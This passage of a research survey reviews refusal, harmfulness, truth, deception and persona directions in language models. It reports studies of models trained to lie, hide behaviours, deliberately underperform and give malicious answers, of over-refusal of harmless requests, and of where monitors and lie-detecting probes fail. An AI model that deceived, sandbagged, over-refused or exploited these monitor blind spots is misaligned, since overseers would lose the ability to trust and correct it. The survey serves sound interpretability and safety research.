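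Those experiments point to a shared component. Joad and colleagues tested Gemma on equal numbers of requests that it should decline and requests that it should answer, chosen so that it refused exactly half of each without steering. Adding any of the 11 vectors at the strength they selected raised refusals to at least 92% of both kinds. The wording of the refusals varied with the vector. A vector from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it is an AI, while vectors from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The researchers compare the effect to a single control knob.

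But differences between the vectors are hard to see when they all push refusals close to 100%. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings, where most of the non-safety vectors took effect more gradually but with a similar balance between correct and mistaken refusals. The one clear exception was the vector from incomplete requests in Qwen-7B-Chat, which left refusals at about 50%, where they had started.

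After the researchers removed the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories, so those refusals must depend on something other than that direction.

Sparse autoencoders gave similar results in Gemma and Llama, the two models that had suitable ones available. A small core of latents was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger set was specific to one or a few. Rebuilding each of the 11 directions from its refusal latents gave a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.85 to 0.97 to the original. The simplest reading is that several partly separate processes contribute to a common decision to decline, as two numbers contribute to one sum in the toy model. A vector that acts on the common part will look like "the" refusal direction in a behavioural test, whichever kind of refusal it came from.

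### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

Most refusal directions come from contrasting harmful and harmless requests. Since chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, the resulting vector could represent whether the model judges the request harmful, whether it decides to refuse, or a mixture of both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B by using cases where the models answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

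They collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They then checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to those for harmful requests the model had refused or to those for harmless requests it had answered. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so those for a harmful request that the model answered were still closer to those for refused harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, the activations grouped by whether the model refused.

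The difference in means at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, and the average cosine between them in Llama-2 was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

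Because both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The right answer for a harmless instruction is therefore "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", as one would expect if the model now judged the instruction harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model towards a negative reply without changing its assessment of the request.

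Joad and colleagues cite two other studies that separate detecting harm from refusing. One is by Zhang and Sun (2026), and the other, by Yeo and colleagues (2025), found separate sparse autoencoder features for the two. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark and study of safety in multilingual models, also presents this separation as one of the main revisions to the single-direction account.

The harmfulness direction is better than the refusal direction for detecting dangerous requests. The refusal direction mostly indicates whether the model is about to refuse, which its reply will soon show, and it gives no warning when the model is about to comply with a harmful request, which is when a warning matters most. It is more useful for studying how a model decides whether to refuse, or why it declines harmless requests.

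Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor. It compares a request's activation with the average harmful and average harmless activations, using 100 examples of each, and combines the results from all layers. They tested it against Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content:

| Requests that the chat model handled wrongly | Chat model | Harmfulness monitor: correct | Llama Guard 3: correct |
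|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Llama-2 7B | 100% | 84% |
| | Llama-3 8B | 79% | 50% |
| | Qwen2 7B | 92% | 50% |
| Harmful but answered | Llama-2 7B | 94% | 46% |
| | Llama-3 8B | 59% | 37% |
| | Qwen2 7B | 55% | 59% |

The monitor does well given that it needs almost no extra computation, and its scores hardly changed after a small fine-tune that taught a model to stop refusing. But in the two newer models, it missed more than 40% of the harmful requests they had answered. Some persuasively worded harmful requests also registered as harmless inside the model, and a monitor that relies on the model's internal representation of harmfulness can't catch those.

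The distinction between harmfulness and refusal affects what "the refusal direction" means in other studies. For the Llama-3 models, Arditi and colleagues chose the template token immediately after the user's instruction, while for most other models they chose the last token before the reply. If harmfulness is clearest near the instruction and refusal near the reply, their 13 vectors may mix the two in different proportions. By the same distinction, the "refusal-compliance" probe in Duan's study is closer to a harmfulness monitor.

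### Refusal across languages

A refusal direction that only represented English phrases such as "I cannot" would have little effect on a conversation in Thai. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Korean, Polish and Yoruba.

A direction found using English prompts influenced refusal in all 14 languages. Directions found using German, Chinese or Thai prompts in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters also worked across the other languages. In Llama-3.1 8B, directions from different languages had high cosine similarity, especially at the layer and token where the original direction was strongest. These directions can be compared without a map between activation spaces because all the activations come from one model.

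Yoruba was a partial exception. Gemma 2 9B complied with 58% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with under 1% in English. Adding the English refusal vector reduced compliance to 0% in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction transfers fully only between languages in which the model has learned to refuse reliably.

Their results also show why a shared direction doesn't guarantee equal safety across languages. They measured how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separate, using the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, distant groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English but between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. The refusal direction is much the same in these languages as in English, but the model separates the two kinds of prompt less cleanly along it.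 A monitor with a threshold set on English prompts could therefore make more mistakes in German. However, the score isn't a reliable guide to behaviour, since the model rarely refused in Yoruba, which scored 0.32, higher than German.

All the prompts were machine translations of English ones, so the experiment doesn't cover requests that are harmful only in a particular country or culture.

### Newer and larger models

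*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) re-derived refusal directions in two somewhat newer models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B (2025), and used steering to check that the vectors behaved as expected. It contrasted prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the vectors should be closer to what Zhao and colleagues mean by refusal.

The Llama-3 results are consistent. Arditi and colleagues chose layer 12 and the fifth token from the end for Llama-3 8B. Joad and colleagues searched the layers again with different prompts and chose the same layer and token for their removal experiments. In Llama-3.1 8B, a later release with the same architecture, Wang and colleagues also found the strongest agreement between languages at around layer 12. The two studies that chose layers differed more on Qwen-7B-Chat, where Arditi and colleagues used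 layer 17 and Joad and colleagues used layer 14. A difference of a few layers between two models may therefore reflect only the choice of prompts.

Reading activations at the end of the prompt may miss a reasoning model's decision about whether to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* read them there for Qwen3-8B, which can write a long chain of reasoning before it replies. If the model makes the decision during that reasoning, the relevant activations come later, and a direction from the prompt may influence the decision without showing what it will be.

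The largest model in these studies is Qwen 72B, from 2023. None of the studies includes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The work that complicates the single-direction account used smaller models. Work on the cones used models with at most 14 billion parameters, work on the different kinds of refusal at most 9 billion, and work on separating harmfulness from refusal at most 8 billion. Joad and colleagues say they make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more, where they think richer internal circuitry might separate directions that act as a single control in small models.

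## Do truth directions become clearer as models grow?

A general truth direction seems to need a more capable model than a refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found even in a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters. Small models can separate true statements from false ones, but often along different directions for different types of statement. These directions tend to become more similar in larger models, though most of the evidence for this comes from simple factual statements in Llama models. Probes for deception also do better on more capable models when the model is prompted to lie, but they do much worse when it has learned to lie through training.

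### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

Besides their statements about cities and Spanish words, Marks and Tegmark built sets of statements comparing two numbers and sets that join two statements with "and" or "or". If a model represents truth in general, a direction found using one set should also separate true statements from false ones in the others.

They first plotted the activations for each set along the two directions in which they varied most. For number comparisons, the plots changed with model size. In LLaMA-2-7B, statements clustered by wording, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each separated into true and false, but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on one set would reverse the true and false labels on the other. In the 70B model, both sets separated in the same direction.

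Probes also generalised better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements correctly, which shared topic or wording can't easily explain. However, in the 70B model, the difference-in-means direction computed from city statements and their negations generalised poorly, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't account for this.

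Steering gave more mixed results. Directions that had little effect outside their own topic in the 13B model worked better in the 70B model, but one that already worked in the smaller model did not improve. Marks and Tegmark repeated their steering test on Spanish statements, using directions from the number comparisons. The difference in means scored 0.26 in the 13B model and 0.66 in the 70B model, while logistic regression scored 0.07 and 0.54. The difference in means from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model.

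### Why probes fail on the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had objected to all such probes. They trained small neural networks to classify the activations of LLaMA 30B, using only affirmative statements (those without "not"). On scientific facts, a topic left out of the training data, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. When they negated the facts, accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in affirmative statements.

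A toy model with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the first number tracks truth and the second tracks whether the two places in a statement belong together:

| Statement | Truth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Spain | false | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Spain | true | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) |

The difference in means for the two affirmative statements is (2, 4). Projecting "Paris is not in Spain" onto it gives 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6, so the probe misclassifies this true statement as false. "Paris is not in France" is false but scores 6, so the probe classifies it as true. The model does represent truth, however, and a probe trained on all four statements can detect it. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0), which classifies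 all four correctly.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found this structure in real models. They approximated the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P is a "polarity-sensitive" direction, which points towards true for affirmative statements and towards false for negated ones. In the toy model, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2).

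A difference in means from affirmative statements alone equals 2(t_G + t_P). The score it gives to a true negated statement, measured from the topic average, is

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

So the probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, and gets them backwards if it is shorter. This would explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance. It also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. The direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it in later ones, and finally the same. This is what would happen if t_G grew relative to t_P from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar change. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but got the negated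 versions almost entirely backwards in layers 4 to 10 and generalised well only in the middle layers. High accuracy on one type of statement is therefore not good evidence that a layer has a general truth direction.

Bürger and colleagues studied Llama-3 8B most closely. Its truth direction t_G separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. Adding "and" statements, "or" statements and German translations didn't reveal an important third dimension. They found similar two-dimensional structures in five more models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The result covers only the types of statement they tested, and they say the truth subspace is *at least* two-dimensional. After they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the probe didn't work on other topics.

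### More capable models, more types of statement

If t_G grows relative to t_P as models become more capable, then probes trained on affirmative statements should start to work on negated ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this on six topics in eight Llama models:

| Models | Topics on which probes generalised to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
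| Llama-2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

They argue that Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probes for a weakness in the models, since four kinds of probe performed almost identically in the more capable models. Size doesn't seem to be the only cause, however. In the table, Llama-3.1 8B did as well as the larger Llama-2 13B and much better than Llama-2 7B, which is nearly the same size but from an earlier generation.

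However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success. By the formula above, a difference in means exceeds 0.5 even when t_G is only slightly longer than t_P, but a useful monitor needs t_G to be much longer. This may be why Bürger and colleagues reported that the affirmative direction fails on negated statements in Llama-3 8B, while Bao and colleagues reported success on most topics in that model's close successor.

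Probes trained on simple statements also worked on other tasks in Llama-3.1 8B, including MMLU's multiple-choice questions, trivia questions and judging whether a summary matches an article. To test a probe as a filter, Bao and colleagues had the model generate 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of all the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of them. Of the accepted answers, 64% were correct, but the probe also accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

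In a control from the same study, random weights replaced Llama-3.1 8B's trained ones, and the probes' AUC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The direction therefore comes from the model's training rather than from the probe.

Larger models' representations of truth don't seem to hold up better when the wording changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos and stray punctuation to statements, put the words in an unusual order, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements. This makes their test stricter than most, because a poor result can't be explained by using an old probe on unfamiliar text. In Llama-3.1 8B, the AUC on simple statements started at 0.96 or more and fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. It fell for every family of models they tried,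 and by about as much on questions the model answered correctly in an ordinary test as on the full set.

The largest of the ten models, Llama-3.1 70B, had the steepest decline. On a scale where 0 means that unfamiliar wording does no harm, it scored −1.53, compared with −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. This counts against the idea that truth becomes steadily clearer with size, but one 70B model isn't much evidence. Its activation vectors also have twice as many dimensions as those of the 8B model, which makes it easier for a probe to overfit. When Haller and colleagues asked the Llama models directly whether each statement was true, the larger ones were slightly more robust.

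In Haller and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1 8B, negation did not worsen the performance of a non-linear probe. This agrees with Bürger and colleagues' account, in which a probe can separate true negated statements from false ones well if its training data includes some negated statements.

### How training could produce a truth direction

A base model's training text contains many falsehoods, so it isn't obvious why the model would represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that models learn to represent truth because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict the next claim better if it represents the text as unreliable. In a collection of annotated news articles, the researchers found that two events from the same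 article were both definitely false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random.

They tested the idea by training small transformers on artificial data. Each example contains two facts, such as France's capital and Churchill's nationality. Either both are correct, or both answers are drawn at random. The second answer is easier to predict if the model has worked out whether the first was correct. When there are many possible answers, the saving is

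H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example, where ρ is the share of correct examples. It reaches a full bit when half the examples are correct, but is only about 0.08 bits when 99% are, the setting in their main experiments.

The model detects a false statement by comparing the answer it expects with the answer it reads. A simplified version needs three numbers, one for Paris, one for Rome, and a constant 1. The model adds the expected answer and subtracts the one in the text:

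| Text | Result | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| France's capital is Paris | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| France's capital is Rome | (1, −1, 1) | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| Italy's capital is Paris | (−1, 1, 1) | (−0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |

In the middle column, the true statement lies exactly halfway between the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate it from both. After the model normalises each activation, as in RMSNorm, the third number is 1 for the true statement and 0.58 for the false ones, and a linear probe can read truth from it. Normalisation also makes the model's next prediction more confident when the statement is true, because that activation is shorter and dividing by its length amplifies the rest of its contents. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, truth becomes linearly readable at the answer token only with normalisation.

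The models first memorised the facts within a few training steps, and then the linear separation between true and false statements emerged much more gradually. This order makes sense, because a model that hasn't learned France's capital has nothing to compare a statement about it with. It may also explain why truth directions are clearer in more capable models, which know more facts and so can make the comparison on more topics.

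The mechanism is plausible, and the researchers report supporting experiments in pretrained models, where false statements early in a text affect later predictions. But the mathematical account covers only a one-layer model and four-word texts. In the artificial data, a "true" answer is just the one that appears most often with its subject, so the same process would lead a real model, however large, to treat a widely repeated misconception as true.

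### Falsehood, belief and deception

A probe that recognises false statements isn't necessarily a lie detector. On a common definition, which Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, adopt, a model lies when it makes a false statement while believing that it is false. "Belief" here means something like information that the model has and uses in other contexts. Deception usually also requires an intention to mislead. These can come apart:

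| Case | False statement? | Contrary belief? | Intent to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets a fact wrong | yes | no | no |
| A user asks for a wrong answer and gets one | yes | yes | no |
| The model, playing an estate agent, denies termites it has been told about | yes | yes | yes |
| The model gives an accurate but misleading answer | no | no | yes |
| Fine-tuning has taught the model to repeat that the sky is green | yes | unclear | unclear |

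If researchers label all false statements "deceptive", a probe can score well by detecting errors or by detecting that the prompt asked for a wrong answer. Marks and Tegmark excluded that kind of compliance, along with deception, from their definition of truth. A truth probe can also miss deception that involves no false statement. Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. Anthropic points out on its alignment research blog that a lie detector also has nothing to assess when a model conceals something by leaving it out.

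Researchers can usually check whether a statement is false, but they have to infer whether the model believes it. A common method is to ask the same question under a neutral prompt and keep only the cases that the model then answers correctly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes labels of this kind in its data from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) adds the requirement that a probe's verdicts on related statements be consistent with one another before they can be called the model's beliefs.

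### Deception probes and model size

Bürger and colleagues trained their truth probe only on simple factual statements, then tested it on lies that Llama-3 8B told in role-play scenarios. It classified 94% of the replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. This is encouraging, but the test had only 104 replies, all from one model. One of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, and the team left out the ambiguous ones.

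The best-known deception probe is by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who paired the same factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive, and trained a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B to tell the two apart. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the published code didn't match the method. The method scores each reply by averaging its tokens' scores, but one line of the evaluation code set the threshold using individual tokens' scores. With the threshold set as the method describes, the probe was still useful but caught only 73.2% of deceptive replies.

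In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested whether linear probes could distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The probes were no better than chance at 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70% to 80% accuracy above 7 billion. Accuracy was above 90% in versions of the models fine-tuned to reason.

They then trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear information about deception was left. They counted 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. These are unlikely to all be separate representations of deception, because deceptive and honest arguments differ in many ways, including tone and vocabulary, and a new probe can use any of these differences. The larger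 model's activations also have more dimensions, so there are more directions to find. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses the same procedure, alongside non-linear probes, to test whether reliable detection needs more than one direction.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran the broadest comparison, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They gave each model trivia questions that it could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, then added one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or 64 that encouraged lying. They tested four detectors:

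- the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues;
- a new probe, which asks the model "did you lie?" and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer;
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and uses only the probabilities of the answers;
- a separate language model that reads the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its reply.

All four detectors were more accurate on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and the model's score on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

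Cooney and colleagues take this as some evidence that the internal representation of honesty becomes more accessible as models improve. They may be right, but two of the four detectors don't read activations, and those improved too. Part of the trend could come from the models' behaviour. For instance, more capable models may more consistently follow instructions to lie, which would give cleaner examples. The researchers also trained a new detector for every model, so the result is evidence only about re-deriving detectors, not about reusing one across models.

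### Lies that come from training

When a prompt tells a model to lie, a probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. Safety researchers worry more about a model that has acquired a hidden goal during training and conceals it. Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), includes both prompted lies and lies by models that researchers fine-tuned to deceive. Cooney and colleagues report that probes and the unrelated-questions method did little better than chance in many of the Liars' Bench settings.

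Some of those failures may be the fault of the tests, because the models may not have been lying. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of the models believed something contrary to what they said. For example, some models had supposedly learned that the user was female and that they should deny knowing it. A model that believed this should use feminine forms when translating "I was very pleased" into French for that user. But on questions of this kind, one earlier model trained to believe that the user was female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

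The researchers therefore built 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each had a hidden behaviour, such as inventing academic citations or deliberately doing badly on maths questions, and denied it when asked. The researchers kept only replies where the chain of thought showed that the model knew about the behaviour. The better version of the secret-gender model used the intended gender in 78% of new situations.

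They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it leaves alone, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected replies whose chain of thought revealed the lie, which favours that method.

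The AUC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the loss came from a misplaced threshold. To find the cause, Cooney and colleagues used prompts to give ordinary models the same secret about the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe did well (0.85), so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe did badly even here, which suggests that this style of lie was too different from its training examples, whether it came from a prompt or fine-tuning. Anthropic raises the related possibility that detectors learn the wrong features when they are trained on scripted lies rather than lies the model produced itself.

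Nobody has measured how detection of *trained* lies changes with capability. The new models all have 27 billion parameters, and the comparison of 31 models used only prompted lies. Even on prompted lies, the best single-layer detector that didn't read the chain of thought reached only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, a recent open model. Cooney and colleagues think detectors may be useful as one of several tools in an audit but can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

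### Changes during a conversation

Marks and Tegmark tested only standalone statements, but a deployed model may read a statement after a long conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracks directions for properties such as factuality from the start of a conversation to the end. The model came to represent some information as non-factual that it had represented as factual at the start, and vice versa. The changes mostly affected information relevant to the conversation, while representations of unrelated general facts usually remained stable.

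Bao and colleagues' results with misleading examples are compatible with this. They placed five worked examples before each MMLU question. Their probes in Llama-3.1 8B were almost equally accurate whether all five examples were correct or the last three were wrong. The examples were about other questions, so they gave the model no reason to reconsider the answer that the probe was judging.

One would also expect such shifts if Ravfogel and colleagues are right that the direction helps a model predict what comes next. During a role-play or a long argument for a false claim, the best prediction often depends on what is true in the conversation, regardless of what is true outside it. A truth probe may then report what the model currently treats as true, and a monitor tested only on isolated statements could give the wrong answer late in a conversation even if the model's weights haven't changed.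 Adding the same steering vector at different points in a conversation can also have very different effects.

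## Do persona directions linked to emergent misalignment recur across models?

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers have linked this change to persona directions in GPT-4o and in several families of open models. Copies of one model trained on different kinds of bad advice end up with nearly the same direction, but this similarity doesn't hold when the training examples are code. Most studies of several base models derived the directions separately in each model instead of reusing a vector from one in the others.

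### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment by accident when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, mentions answers that praised dictators and recommended crimes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the effect differs from a jailbreak because the model can still refuse directly harmful requests.

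The most informative control kept the flawed code but changed the requests to present it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the intention behind the code seems to matter.

To measure misalignment, a second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excludes gibberish. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Rates from studies that use different questions are therefore hard to compare.

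The security-course control doesn't work in every model. Nadaf fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the two datasets. The copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced a stronger effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the smallest of these models had 0.5 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) later found similar rates with the same three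 subjects. Its medical, financial and sports models gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts from outside their training subjects.

Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a very small change to the weights, a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on one weight matrix. The adapter changes a layer's output from Wx to Wx + b(a·x), where W is the original weight matrix and x is the input. Training adjusts only the vector a, which determines what triggers the change, and the vector b, which is the single direction added to the output.

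It's less clear how the change unfolds during training. Researchers had reported a distinctive pattern in how the adapter changes from one checkpoint to the next, but Rao and colleagues (2026) did not find it. Nadaf gives the failed replication little weight because it had no repeat runs or significance tests.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment without giving the model bad answers to imitate. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect advice or insecure code. Because a reward gives a model much less information than a written example does, they take the result as a hint that training draws on a representation of misbehaviour that the model already has.

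### One direction in several copies

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for that representation in fine-tuned copies of one model. For each copy, they computed a direction as the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. Nadaf reports that the cosine between two copies' directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers, even though the copies were fine-tuned on different datasets.

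Removing one copy's misalignment direction from all its layers cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two copies trained on different data, with different adapter settings, cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%. Adding the direction to the original model made it misaligned.

Direct reuse worked here, but this was an easy case because all the copies started from the same weights. The experiment shows that fine-tuning one model on different kinds of bad data can shift it in the same direction, but it doesn't show that separately trained models share a direction.

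Copies of one model might also look alike because they are copies, so the comparison needs a baseline. Nadaf measured to what extent fine-tuning had shifted the activations of the three published Qwen copies in a common direction, and they scored 0.90 out of 1. Random adapters of matching size scored 0.11, well above the 0.014 expected from unrelated directions but far below the published copies.

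A cosine can understate agreement too. In a copy of the model fine-tuned with a rank-1 adapter, the direction the adapter wrote had a cosine of only 0.04 with the difference-in-means direction. Later layers partly turned one into the other, and by layer 40 the cosine between the resulting shifts rose to 0.42. This resembles the way the perpendicular refusal directions affect each other in later layers.

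### When the training data is code

The convergence depends on the training data, even among copies of one model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, noticed that the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice. They therefore added a dataset of insecure code and one in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the datasets in another format, for example by turning a piece of bad medical advice into a Python function that returned the wrong answer.

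| Base model | Training sets compared | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
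| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The fifth row is the most informative because its two datasets have the same content. Format also affected how much misalignment the training produced, with the code versions producing roughly half as much on average.

Li and colleagues then repeated the test of removing one copy's direction from another. An Olmo copy trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction raised it to 15.28%. A monitor or edit based on the insecure-code direction would therefore have been counterproductive on the medical copy.

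The increase is hard to explain, since removing a nearly perpendicular direction should have little effect. The comparison also lacks a control that removes a random direction, so part of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model. The cosines are stronger evidence, and they make it unlikely that one vector represents emergent misalignment in general.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Difference in means yields a direction without a description of what it represents. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to get both. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer while the model processed pretraining text, because they expected the important concepts to form before post-training. Its dictionary had 2.1 million latents, which they narrowed down in four steps:

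1. Run 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, and measure how much each latent's average activation rises.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents that rise most.
3. Steer the original model with each of these latents, at a strength that leaves at most 10% of its answers incoherent, and keep the ones that cause the most misalignment.
4. Interpret the latents that remain by looking at the texts that activate them most.

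Of the ten remaining latents, the one with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in copies fine-tuned on several different subjects.

Most of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, satire or fiction, and their effects differ. The toxic persona direction made GPT-4o recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, whereas one of the sarcasm directions reduced its accuracy. Copies trained on absurdly bad advice gave more satirical answers than copies trained on subtly bad advice, and their sarcasm latents were more active. None of the copies behaved quite like a model steered with a single latent. GPT-4o therefore seems to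 have a group of related directions, with different training sets strengthening different ones.

The toxic persona latent also separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one. In one experiment, the researchers mixed bad examples into good training data. The latent became clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, but the copies' answers showed misalignment only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a GPT-4o copy trained to cheat on programming tests. That copy scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

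An early warning of this kind would be useful, but the test was favourable because the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for and chose the latent using misaligned models from the same set of experiments. They did check that the latent would still be among the 100 that rose most if they used only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. They also note that their fine-tuning was brief, so a dictionary trained beforehand still fitted the model. A longer training run might need other tools.

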